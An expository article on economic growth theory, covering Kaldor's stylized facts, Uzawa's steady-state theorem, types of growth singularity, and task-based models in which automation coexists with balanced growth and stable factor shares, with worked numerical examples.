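# Whether growth models can explain steady growth and stable factor shares and still allow a growth singularity

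## The facts to be explained and what a growth singularity is

Growth theory is the part of economics that builds mathematical models of how output rises over decades and centuries. Economists judge these models first by whether they reproduce the nearly steady growth in output per person that the richest countries have had for a very long time. In the United States that rate has been roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), though Jones also thinks it distinctly possible that growth will speed up once machines can do the work of human minds. Some growth models contain paths on which the growth rate climbs without limit, or on which output becomes infinite at a definite date. Economists call such an outcome a singularity, a term borrowed from mathematics. The question is whether one theory can fit the steady growth of the industrial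 era and also contain such paths.

### Kaldor's facts and how exact they are

The regularities are named after Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist who in 1961 proposed a short list of "stylized facts" that any theory of growth should start from. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) point out in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* that Kaldor's paper presents no data. He drew the patterns from other people's scattered findings about the world before 1950. In modern terms, the facts are that output per worker and capital per worker each grow at a constant rate, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers have no trend.

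Any two of these last three determine the third, because capital's share of income equals the return on capital multiplied by the ratio of capital to output. For the United States since the Second World War, Herrendorf and colleagues draw trend lines at a gross return of 11.1 per cent and a capital stock worth 2.89 years of output. Multiplying these gives capital 32 per cent of income and leaves 68 per cent for labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use only the two facts that automation seems most likely to upset, steady growth of output per person and a steady labour share.

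In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) puts American output per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars, a rise of nearly 17 times. Growth averaged 1.76 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 per cent from 1929 to 2007. The Great Depression cut output per person by almost a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its old peak. Over the centuries before 1900, however, growth accelerated. The labour share averaged 65.8 per cent from 1948 to 2000 in Jones's figures, but was 61.3 per cent in 2012 and has kept falling since. A different official series, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), stood at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest since 1947.

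The facts are approximate, and over periods of twenty years they can be quite rough. Herrendorf and colleagues find that American output per worker grew by 2.7 per cent a year between 1947 and 1967, 1.4 per cent over the next two decades, 1.7 per cent over the two after that, and 1.1 per cent in the decade to 2017. In Britain the rate fell from 2.8 per cent to 0.3 per cent between the first and last of those periods. They defend Kaldor on the grounds that he claimed constant trends, not constant values, and that constant trends still describe most of the postwar data tolerably well. This looseness matters less for the question of explosive growth, where a theory has to explain at least why income rose 17-fold, through electrification, the assembly line and the computer, without the growth rate rising too.

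### The production function and its parts

Nearly every argument about automation and growth runs through a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output for any quantities of inputs. With capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L, output is

Y = Z · F(A_K K, A_L L).

Z is the stock of ideas, meaning technology that raises the productivity of all inputs equally. A_K is capital-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding machines, and A_L is labour-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding workers.

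Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output, since a second copy of every factory and its staff should produce as much as the first. For example, with the Cobb-Douglas form F = K^(1/3) L^(2/3) and all the technology terms set to 1, 27 units of capital and 8 of labour produce 3 × 4 = 12 units of output, and doubling both inputs raises output to 24. Doubling the capital alone raises output to only about 15.1, because each extra machine adds less than the one before when the amount of labour is fixed.

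In competitive markets, each unit of an input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. In the example, the marginal product of labour is 1, so eight workers earn 8 of the 12 units of output and the owners of capital earn the other 4. Labour's share is therefore two-thirds. With constant returns, the payments always add up exactly to output.

People save a fraction s of output Y, which becomes new capital, and a fraction δ of the capital stock K wears out each year, so capital changes by sY − δK. If output is 100, capital is 300, s is 21 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, saving adds 21 units of capital and wear removes 15, so capital grows by 2 per cent to 306. If output also grows by 2 per cent, the ratio of capital to output stays at 3, and capital grows by 2 per cent again the next year. This is balanced growth, a path on which output and capital grow at the same constant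 rate and factor shares do not change. An economy on such a path satisfies all of Kaldor's facts.

How the capital share changes as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. Suppose capital per worker doubles. The price of capital services relative to the wage must fall until firms want to use all the capital, and the lower σ is, the further it must fall. If σ between capital and labour is 0.5, the relative price falls to a quarter of its old level. Capital's income then halves relative to labour's, and a capital share of one-third shrinks to one-fifth. If σ is 2, the relative price falls only to about 71 per cent of its old level, and the capital share rises from one-third to 41 per cent. If σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the relative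 price halves and the shares don't change.

The same number governs whether capital can carry growth without labour. When σ is constant but different from one, the production function takes the form

Y = Z [(A_K K)^ρ + (A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

so that ρ is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. Set the technology terms to 1 again and fix labour at 100. With σ = 0.5, output is 50 when capital is 100 and 99 when capital is 10,000, and no amount of capital will ever bring it to 100. The scarce input sets a ceiling. With σ = 2 the same two capital stocks produce 400 and 12,100, and there is no ceiling.

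Complementarity also determines which kind of technology raises output most. In the σ = 0.5 economy with 10,000 units of capital and 100 of labour, doubling A_K raises output from 99.0 to 99.5, while doubling A_L raises it to 196. This is why standard theory relies on labour-augmenting progress. If A_L grows at 2 per cent a year and saving is high enough for capital to keep pace, both arguments of F grow at 2 per cent, and constant returns make output grow at the same rate. The ratio between the two arguments stays constant, so the factor shares do too. At the opposite extreme, output in the AK economy is proportional to capital alone, Y = A_K K. Production needs no workers, and output grows at the rate sA_K − δ for as long as people keep saving.

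Most of these theories use a task model to represent automation. Output requires many tasks, each done by labour or, once automated, by capital. The automated share b is the fraction of tasks that capital does, so an economy with 100 equally important tasks, 40 of them automated, has b = 0.4, and full automation means b = 1. The elasticity of substitution between tasks need not equal the elasticity between capital and labour in the economy as a whole, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same. Papers also use different symbols, so a single set is useful.

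| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y, K, L | output, capital, labour |
| s, δ | share of output saved; share of capital that wears out each year |
| σ | elasticity of substitution, between tasks or between capital and labour |
| ρ | (σ − 1)/σ: negative for complements, positive for substitutes |
| A_K, A_L | capital-augmenting and labour-augmenting technology |
| Z | ideas, which raise the productivity of all inputs alike |
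| φ | strength of the feedback from existing ideas to new ones |
| b | automated share of tasks |

### Two kinds of growth explosion

Writers have used "singularity" in different senses, which Aghion, Jones and Jones sort into two types in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. On their reading, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction was of a Type II explosion, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045, seems to have expected Type I. Only Type II is a singularity in the mathematical sense, so the term "growth singularity" is best reserved for it.

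An economy whose growth rate began at 2 per cent and doubled every generation would be an example of a Type I singularity. After ten generations it would be growing at about 2,000 per cent a year, far above any historical rate, but its output on any given day would still be finite.

Type II needs a stronger feedback, and the simplest example is an equation for ideas that Aghion and colleagues use:

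dZ/dt = Z^(1+φ).

The growth rate of ideas is this divided by Z, which is Z^φ. If φ is zero, the growth rate is constant. If φ is negative, growth slows as ideas accumulate, because the easy discoveries go first. If φ is positive, each idea makes the next ones come faster in proportional terms. To solve the equation, divide both sides by Z^(1+φ) and integrate from date 0, when the stock of ideas is Z₀, to date t:

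(Z₀^(−φ) − Z^(−φ)) / φ = t, and so Z(t) = (Z₀^(−φ) − φt)^(−1/φ).

With φ positive, the bracket shrinks steadily as time passes, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1 / (φ Z₀^φ).

A quantity approaching zero, raised to a negative power, grows past any finite value. Because Z multiplies everything the economy produces, output also becomes infinite at t*.

Let φ be 0.5 and, since the units of Z are arbitrary, let Z₀ be 0.0004. Then Z₀^φ is 0.02, so the stock of ideas starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, and t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. The table compares this path with two others that also start at 2 per cent, and gives the stock of ideas as a multiple of its initial level.

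| Years from the start | φ = −0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 75 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

Growth on the explosive path rises slowly for the first 50 years. The growth rate is only 4 per cent in year 50, but it reaches 20 per cent by year 90 and 200 per cent by year 99. Any positive φ leads to a singularity, though a small φ can delay it for a long time. With φ = 0.1 and the same starting point, t* is 500 years away.

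Trammell and Korinek (2020), an earlier and longer version of their survey, uses doubling times to give the intuition. In its example, which corresponds to φ = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the technology level does. If the first doubling takes one period, the second takes half a period and the third a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into two periods. For smaller positive values of φ, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took (about 71 per cent when φ = 0.5), and the total time is still finite. At φ = 0, every doubling takes equally long, so the total time is infinite. In the Type I example, the doublings get shorter, but too slowly for the total time to be finite.

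A positive φ is hard to reconcile with the steady growth among Kaldor's facts. American income per person has risen 17-fold since 1870. If ideas had risen as much along the φ = 0.5 path, their growth rate would have gone from 2 per cent to more than 8, but no such acceleration occurred. Trammell and Korinek go further and conclude that φ, as defined here, must have been below zero, because the number of researchers has grown for generations while productivity growth has been roughly constant or falling. The simplest mechanism for a singularity therefore cannot describe the past. A theory that also includes explosive growth in the future needs something to change along the way. Automation is the obvious candidate, because it lets an input that people can accumulate without limit do the work of one that they cannot.

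### Why infinite output is impossible and the classification still useful

No economy will ever produce an infinite amount of anything. Trammell and Korinek concede this, and add that basic physics also rules out exponential growth for ever. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10^86, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody rejects balanced growth as a description of the twentieth century for this reason. A growth model holds over a range, and outside that range something it leaves out, such as land or energy, limits growth. Trammell and Korinek ask whether growth could resemble one of the explosive paths for some time before that happens.

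How much time there would be depends on how far off the limits are. In the later version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek report that humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, and that natural resources earn under 5 per cent of income, a share that is not appreciably rising. If energy use rose in step with Z, which is a crude assumption, a 5,000-fold margin would last for more than four centuries under steady 2 per cent growth. On the φ = 0.5 path it would run out about 17 months before t*, when ideas would be growing at about 140 per cent a year. The limit would prevent the path from reaching infinity, but only after nearly everything else that makes it remarkable had happened.

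The classification is worth keeping because it sorts assumptions by whether they make growth accelerate, and how sharply, until some other limit binds. The physical objection is stronger when the limit is close, and that limit need not be the total supply of energy. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and is capped by Carnot's theorem, while the speed of computation has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War. If output depends on an essential input that barely improves and has no substitute, growth can stall even while most of the sunlight is unused.

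## Why automation is hard to reconcile with steady growth

In 1961 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved that, with constant returns to scale, an economy can grow steadily only if its technology works as though it multiplied workers and left machines unchanged. This result has troubled growth theorists ever since, because so much visible progress is in machines. Automation makes the difficulty worse by changing which work needs people.

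### Uzawa's theorem

Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, looked for a clear statement and direct proof of the theorem and found none, even in Uzawa's own article. Their version allows technology to change in any way over time. Output is Y = F(K, L; t), with constant returns to K and L at every date t. People consume C, capital changes by Y − C − δK, and labour grows at a constant rate n. Suppose that Y, C and K each grow at a constant rate for ever, with constant factor shares that are both above zero, and that output per worker grows at the rate g_y. Then along this path

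Y = G(K, A_L L),

where the function G never changes and A_L grows at the rate g_y.

Schlicht (2006), in *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem*, gave a proof that takes only a few lines and does not need the condition on factor shares. Jones and Scrimgeour (2008) adopted it in *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem*. The first step is to show that capital and output grow at the same rate. If capital grows at a constant rate, investment must grow at that rate too, because it covers both depreciation and additions to the capital stock. Output is the sum of investment and consumption. If these two grew at different constant rates, the growth rate of output would rise over time towards the faster rate. Output can therefore grow at a constant rate only if consumption, investment and capital all grow at that rate.

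For the second step, take the economy at date 0, when Y₀ = F(K₀, L₀; 0), and multiply both inputs by e^((n + g_y)t). By constant returns, output rises in the same proportion:

Y₀ e^((n + g_y)t) = F(K₀ e^((n + g_y)t), L₀ e^((n + g_y)t); 0).

The left-hand side is actual output at date t, and the first input on the right is actual capital at that date. Labour has grown only at the rate n, so the second input is the actual workforce multiplied by e^(g_y t). Output at date t is therefore what the technology of date 0 would have produced with the same capital and e^(g_y t) times as many workers. Capital grows as fast as output because people make it out of output, so technology has to make up exactly for the slower growth of labour.

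If the production function is F(A_K K, A_L L) and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is not one, factor shares stay constant only if A_K K and A_L L grow at the same rate. With constant returns, output grows at that rate too. K already grows as fast as output, so A_K cannot grow. Z multiplies both inputs, so it cannot grow steadily either unless A_K falls to offset it. If σ is 0.5 and effective capital, A_K K, outgrows effective labour, A_L L, by 2 per cent a year, capital's share falls from one-third to 16 per cent in 50 years.

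The Cobb-Douglas case looks like an exception, but Jones and Scrimgeour point out that it fits the theorem as it stands. When σ is one,

(A_K K)^α (A_L L)^(1−α) = K^α (A_K^(α/(1−α)) A_L L)^(1−α),

so anyone can rewrite progress in machines as progress in labour. With α equal to one-third, machines that improve by 3 per cent a year have the same effect as workers who improve by 1.5 per cent.

### Better and cheaper machines

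Machines have improved a great deal. *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) reports that the quality-adjusted price of equipment in the United States fell by 3.8 per cent a year relative to consumption goods between 1947 and 2013. Giving up the same amount of consumption therefore bought about 13 times as much equipment in 2013 as in 1947. The relative price of investment goods as a whole fell by 2 per cent a year. In a growth model, these falling prices have the same effect as a rising A_K. Since most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below one, the Cobb-Douglas rewriting is not possible, and the model implies that growth should not have been balanced.

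Schlicht concluded that steady growth is "a highly singular and therefore highly improbable case". He recalls that around 1970 many theorists, himself included, gave up on the growth theory of the time because they did not want to build on such shaky foundations.

### Zeira's model of automation

So far machines have only got better at the work they already do. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled innovations that let machines take over work from people, which reduce the need for labour but raise the need for capital. In the simplified version that Aghion and colleagues use, output depends on n tasks:

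Y = Z X₁^(α₁) X₂^(α₂) … X_n^(α_n), where the exponents add up to one.

One worker produces one unit of any task that is not yet automated, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any task that is. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so buyers spend a fixed share of income on each task, equal to its exponent, whatever it costs. Let α be the sum of the exponents on the automated tasks. If firms spread capital over these tasks and labour over the rest in the best way, output is, up to a constant,

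Y = Z K^α L^(1−α).

Automating another task moves its exponent from labour to capital. If all tasks are equally important, capital's exponent α equals the share of tasks that are automated, b, and is also capital's share of income.

Now let Z grow at the rate g. Output per worker grows at g plus α times the growth rate of capital per worker. On a balanced path these two growth rates are equal, so g_y = g + α g_y, and therefore

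g_y = g / (1 − α).

Better ideas raise output, and people save part of the increase as new capital, which raises output again. The larger the share of tasks that capital can do (α), the more of the effect carries over from each round to the next. If ideas improve at a rate g of 1.33 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year when α is one-third, by 2.7 per cent when it is one-half, and by 13 per cent when it is 0.9. Capital's share of income also rises, from 33 to 50 to 90 per cent.

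Nothing like this has happened in two centuries of automation. If g is fixed at 1.33 per cent, capital's share would have had to rise from 24 to 40 per cent to explain even the slight pick-up in American growth after 1929. *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2003) plots labour's share of corporate output in the United States and France over about 80 years and finds large swings that last a decade or two, but no trend. Labour's share has fallen since 2000, as Zeira's model would predict, but growth has slowed over the same period.

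A fall in g could have kept growth steady as α rose, but capital's share would still have risen, because it equals α. In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) acknowledge two shortcomings of Zeira's 1998 model: labour's share goes to zero in the long run, and the Solow residual, the part of output growth that growth in inputs cannot account for, is zero. Both predictions contradict the evidence.

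### How the elasticity divides the possibilities

Zeira's results depend on an elasticity of exactly one. The outcomes above and below one are very different, and much of the dispute about explosive growth is over which side the economy is on. From here on, σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the constant-elasticity production function introduced earlier, Y = Z [(A_K K)^ρ + (A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

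If σ is above one, capital can drive growth alone, without further automation. Output is then always greater than Z A_K K, however much capital there already is, so capital grows at a rate of at least sZA_K − δ. If people save 21 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and Z A_K is one-half, capital grows by at least 5.5 per cent a year, with no new ideas and no new tasks for machines. If labour-augmenting progress is slower than that, labour's share shrinks towards zero. Trammell and Korinek note that if A_K also keeps rising, growth speeds up without limit, which is a Type I explosion.

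Kaldor's facts can still hold with σ above one, but only if machines are unproductive enough. In the same example, suppose A_L grows by 2 per cent a year. As long as Z A_K is below one-third, capital accumulation alone cannot sustain 2 per cent growth, so labour-augmenting progress determines the growth rate and growth is balanced. Any improvement in machines raises capital's share, and a large enough improvement moves the economy past the threshold permanently. An economist who believes σ is above one therefore has to explain why seven decades of falling equipment prices did not push the economy past that threshold.

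When σ is exactly one, better machines are equivalent to better workers, so they are compatible with balanced growth. Capital accumulation alone eventually stops because of diminishing returns. Automation disrupts balanced growth because each newly automated task raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income.

If σ is below one, output can never exceed Z A_L L, so labour limits output. Kaldor's facts hold if A_L grows steadily and A_K does not grow. Capital accumulation cannot cause an explosion while production still needs labour, however much people save and however cheap machines become. An explosion would have to come from A_L or Z, for example through a positive φ in the equation for ideas. Automation can still raise the limit on output, because in a task model with complements it can act as labour-augmenting progress. But this case does not explain why cheaper machines in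 the past did not push capital's share down.

### Why progress might favour labour

Economists have two well-known answers, and both are about machines that improve at what they already do. In Acemoglu's answer, innovators have a reason to augment labour. Scientists in his model choose between inventing goods that workers make and goods that capital makes. If there are n goods of the first kind, the profit from one more is proportional to wL/n, where w is the wage and L is the workforce, because the workforce is spread over all of them. If there are m goods of the second kind, the profit from one more is proportional to rK/m, where r is the rental price of capital and K is the capital stock. Discoveries also build on earlier ones in the same field, so a scientist invents new goods at a rate proportional to n in the first field and m in the second. The n and the m cancel, so the reward for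 a scientist's time depends only on wL or rK, the total income of the factor that makes the goods.

The two rewards balance at one particular ratio of capital income to labour income. If σ is below one, the economy tends to return to that ratio. When capital's share is too high, scientists turn to goods that capital makes, effective capital becomes more plentiful, and its share falls. But people can also accumulate capital by saving, whereas effective labour per worker grows only through invention. In the long run, therefore, all growth in effective capital comes from saving. Scientists working on goods that capital makes invent just enough to replace those that become obsolete, and all net technical progress augments labour.

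When σ is above one, the feedback reverses. A balanced path still exists, but it is unstable. A small disturbance sends the economy towards either a Type I explosion, with purely capital-augmenting progress, or a path on which consumption grows faster than capital. So Acemoglu's model allows both stable steady growth and an explosion, but not at the same σ.

The model needs the strong assumption that an invention that augments labour makes further inventions of that type easier without making capital-augmenting ones easier. Acemoglu shows that no balanced path exists if each discovery helps both types equally, or if research uses ordinary output instead of scarce scientists. He knew of no direct test of the assumption. Patents do tend to cite earlier patents from the same industry, but citations don't show which factor an invention augments. Schlicht objects that theories of this kind need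 the trade-off between types of invention to stay fixed for decades or even centuries, which he finds less likely than labour-augmenting progress itself.

Falling equipment prices are also hard to reconcile with the model, which has no net capital-augmenting progress in the long run. Acemoglu can answer that the model allows such progress during a transition, though 66 years would be a long transition. He also suggests that electricity and computers augmented labour by widening the range of things workers can do. He may well be right about their uses, but falling computer prices still make capital cheaper.

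Grossman and colleagues accept that machines improve and look for something that offsets the effect on factor shares. Their candidate is schooling. Let E be the level of education, γ the combined rate at which machines improve and get cheaper, and F_K, F_L and F_E the marginal products of capital, labour and schooling. They prove that balanced growth with constant factor shares requires

(1 − σ) γ = σ (F_L / F_K) · ∂(F_E / F_L)/∂K · dE/dt,

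where σ is the elasticity between capital and labour with schooling held fixed. If education never changes, the right-hand side is zero and Uzawa's result returns: either σ is one or machines do not improve. The same happens if schooling merely turns each worker into a larger number of effective workers, as most growth models assume, because F_E/F_L then does not depend on K. When σ is below one, schooling must keep rising, and extra capital must raise the value of schooling by more than it raises the value of raw labour.

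Improving machines then make effective capital more plentiful, which lowers capital's share. They also make education more worthwhile, so people study longer, which raises the demand for capital relative to labour and pushes capital's share back up. Grossman and colleagues choose a class of production functions in which these two effects cancel exactly, and output behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function of effective capital and population even though σ is below one. With a capital share of one-third, each percentage point of γ adds half a percentage point to growth per person.

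The history of schooling fits this explanation, since years of education rose steadily from Americans born in 1876 to those born in 1982. But the offset has to be exact, which Grossman and colleagues acknowledge is a knife-edge condition. In the version of their model where people divide their lives between school and work, the fraction spent at work must also shrink at a constant rate for as long as machines improve, which is more plausible for the past century than for the next few.

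In *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, Casey and Horii (2023) add a third input, such as land or energy, instead of relying on schooling. If the elasticity between capital and this input is exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas rewriting works for that pair, and better machines are equivalent to more productive land or energy. The solution still requires an elasticity of exactly one, but the elasticity between capital and labour can now be below one. Some studies put the elasticity between capital and energy, or between buildings and land, close to one, though Casey and Horii call the evidence inconclusive.

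## The case that one model does both: automation with steady growth

Acemoglu, Grossman and colleagues, and Casey and Horii all explain how growth can stay steady while machines get better at the work they already do. In their models, machines never take over tasks from people, which is the process that made Zeira's model inconsistent with the Kaldor facts. Aghion and colleagues address that problem in a model they circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. In its simplest version, automation is the only kind of progress and the automated share b rises towards one, yet growth settles at a constant rate and workers keep most of the income. Growth can explode in the same model once b reaches one, so this model is the main candidate for a theory that covers both past steady growth and a possible singularity.

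### A task model with complements

The set-up is Zeira's with one change. One worker still does one unit of any task that people do, and one unit of capital does one unit of any task that machines do. But the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is now below one, so the tasks are complements and ρ is negative. If the tasks are numbered from 0 to 1 and X_i is the amount of task i, output is

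Y = Z (∫₀¹ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ).

Machines do a fraction b of the tasks. All tasks matter equally, so firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and workers evenly over the others. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1−b) workers. Putting these amounts into the formula gives

Y = Z [b (K/b)^ρ + (1−b) (L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

= Z [b^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−b)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

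The formula is easiest to handle when σ is 0.5, so that ρ is −1. With Z set to 1 it becomes

Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1−b)²/L).

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 100 workers and 400 units of capital, and machines do half the tasks. Each automated task then has 8 units of capital, each of the others has 2 workers, and output is 320. If machines take over ten more tasks, each of the 60 automated tasks has 6.7 units of capital, each of the remaining 40 has 2.5 workers, and output rises to 400. Labour was scarce relative to capital, and automation let the economy use capital in tasks where the shortage of labour had limited output.

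Aghion and colleagues show that automating a task raises output only if K/b is greater than L/(1−b), meaning that each automated task already gets more capital than each other task gets workers. With 50 units of capital instead of 400, going from 50 to 60 automated tasks would cut output from 133 to 114.

### Why automation works like better workers

The formula has the same shape as the standard constant-elasticity production function, with

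A_K = (1/b)^(1/(1−σ)) and A_L = (1/(1−b))^(1/(1−σ)).

As b rises, A_L rises (from 4 to 6.25 in the example) and A_K falls (from 4 to 2.8). Automation therefore has the same effect as adding workers and removing machines. Aghion and colleagues call this result surprising because automation gives machines more to do, so one would expect it to augment capital.

Automation makes capital useful for more tasks but leaves less of it for each one. When tasks are complements, the second effect is larger, so automation makes capital less effective. It makes labour more effective, because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks. If the number of tasks left to people halves, each of those tasks gets twice as many workers, and labour limits output in only half as many tasks. With σ at 0.5, these two effects together quadruple the output that a given workforce could support if capital were unlimited.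 If σ between tasks were above one, automation would instead make capital more effective and labour less effective.

Automation therefore meets one of the two conditions in Uzawa's theorem. It augments labour without making anyone faster or more skilled, but A_K falls, whereas the theorem requires it to stay constant.

American data show some sign of this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate A_L from output per worker and labour's share of income, then find the A_K that accounts for the rest of productivity growth. For private business between 1950 and 2023, A_L grew by 2.4 per cent a year and A_K fell by 1.2 per cent a year. A task model predicts a decline in A_K when firms spread capital over more and more tasks, whereas the decline is hard to explain by machines getting worse.

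### Baumol's cost disease and the capital share

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and later manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. This pattern is called Baumol's cost disease. In the task model, it results from machines and saving. As people accumulate capital, machine-made goods become plentiful and cheap relative to goods made by people. Because the two kinds of goods are complements, purchases of machine-made goods rise too little to offset their lower price, and their share of spending falls.

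The ratio of capital income to labour income is

(b/(1−b))^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ.

The first term rises with automation, and the second falls as capital accumulates because ρ is negative. Capital's share rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. In the example, automating ten more tasks raises the share from 20 to 36 per cent. If capital then grows from 400 to 900 units, the output of each automated good rises by a factor of 2.25, and its price relative to a good made by people falls to about a fifth of its earlier level. Capital's share returns to 20 per cent, though output has risen from 320 to 500 and machines still do 60 of the tasks.

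Computers show the second force on its own. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Prices have fallen faster than use has grown. A low elasticity would produce this pattern, but computers are a small part of the capital stock, and the share of income paid to all capital has not fallen with theirs.

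Aghion and colleagues suggest that the race could explain why farming and manufacturing have shrunk as shares of the economy while machines took them over. They describe industries automated early as continually losing share on the steady path, as their prices fall. But in the model, once the ratio of capital to output has settled, an automated good's share of spending is proportional to b^(−ρ), which rises slightly as b does. The good loses share when machines take it over. If b is 0.8 in the economy worked through below, spending on the good falls by a factor of about 15 at that moment. A whole industry would shrink gradually if machines took over its tasks one after another, ahead of tasks elsewhere.

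### A path with steady growth

Aghion and colleagues choose paths for b and work out what follows, without modelling what determines b. They could have made automation the result of research, but they judged that whether automation or cheaper goods would have the larger effect then depends on details nobody knows well enough.

The most important path has firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, so that

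db/dt = θ (1−b).

The share of tasks left to people, 1−b, then shrinks at the rate θ and never quite reaches zero. Since A_L is 1/(1−b) raised to the power 1/(1−σ), it grows at the constant rate

g = θ / (1−σ).

A_K falls more and more slowly, because b can't rise above one. In the limit, A_K is constant and all progress augments labour, as Uzawa's theorem requires. The economy therefore approaches, but never reaches, a path on which output and capital both grow at the rate g. Economists call such a path asymptotic.

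Saving determines how much capital there is along the path. Setting net saving, sY − δK, equal to gK gives the ratio of capital to output:

K/Y = s / (g + δ).

Capital's share of income at any date is b^(1−ρ) (Z K/Y)^ρ, which approaches (Z K/Y)^ρ as b approaches one.

Suppose σ is 0.5, Z is 1, the workforce is constant, and firms automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Suppose also that people save 21 per cent of output and 5 per cent of the capital stock wears out each year. Growth then approaches 0.01/0.5, or 2 per cent a year. The ratio of capital to output approaches 0.21/0.07, or 3, and capital's share approaches one-third. These values are close to the American figures usually used to illustrate Kaldor's facts.

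If machines did no tasks at the start, they do 90 per cent of them after 230 years and 99 per cent after 460. People then do only one task in a hundred but still earn 67 per cent of income, because output cannot grow much without their work. Wages grow along with output, although the workforce has not changed in size or ability.

Aghion and colleagues illustrate the path with a similar simulation, which begins with no automated tasks and runs for 500 years. Capital's share rises slowly from zero to about one-third. The economy as a whole therefore looks stable even though machines eventually take over nearly every task.

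Counterintuitively, more saving lowers capital's share in this economy. If people saved 28 per cent of output instead of 21, the ratio of capital to output would approach 4 and capital's share one-quarter. Seth Benzell, one of two economists who evaluated the work of Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, thought its main omission was changes in the saving rate. In his own models, young people save from their wages and retired people spend, so automation that shifts income from workers to owners can reduce saving. If the saving rate in the example fell to 14 per cent, capital's share would rise to one-half. Growth would still approach 2 per cent, but the stability of factor shares depends on saving habits that automation might change.

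### When automation is too fast

The path also depends on automation being slow enough for capital to keep up, as Aghion and colleagues note in a footnote crediting the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the example economy, output cannot exceed the capital stock by much once b is close to one, because every automated task needs capital. Even with unlimited labour, saving could add at most 21 per cent to the capital stock each year, while 5 per cent of the stock would wear out. Capital therefore cannot grow faster than about 16 per cent a year in the long run. If automation augments labour faster than that, capital becomes the scarce input.

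The table gives the long-run outcome for different rates of automation, with everything else unchanged.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth of output | Capital-output ratio | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3.0 | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 4% | 8% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 8% or more | 16% | 1.0 | 100% |

At 8 per cent, firms automate half of the remaining tasks about every nine years. Once automation reaches this rate, speeding it up further does not change long-run growth. The economy becomes an AK economy, and labour's share falls to zero even though machines never take over the last tasks. Growth is very fast but constant, so neither type of explosion occurs.

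Labour keeps a share of income if θ/(1−σ) is below sZ − δ. The American economy would easily meet this condition at growth rates close to historical ones. But if automation were fast enough, labour's share could be near zero even in a world where a few tasks could never be automated. The model also links the two Kaldor facts, steady growth and stable factor shares, because a lasting rise in the rate of automation raises both growth and capital's share. A rise that doubles growth from 2 to 4 per cent increases capital's share by about ten percentage points.

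### What the steady path requires

The path needs Z to be constant, so that automation is the only form of technical change. Aghion and colleagues think this is too extreme. Farmers, for example, got the plow, then the tractor, the combine harvester and GPS, and each improved how machines did tasks that machines (or draught animals) had already taken over. If ideas improve all inputs alike, Z multiplies capital as well as labour, and effective capital outgrows effective labour. When Z grows by 0.4 per cent a year in the example economy, capital's share on the limiting path shrinks by about a third every century. Aghion and colleagues mention a possible repair, in which improvements in machines exactly offset the fall in A_K, but leave it to later work.

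Jones and Tonetti's sector data support this criticism. A_K fell in motor vehicles, retail and software between 1987 and 2017, but it rose by 8.6 per cent a year in computer manufacturing over the same period, and by 2.4 per cent a year in farming between 1950 and 2021. Automation alone cannot raise A_K when tasks are complements, so something else must have been improving fast in computer manufacturing and farming.

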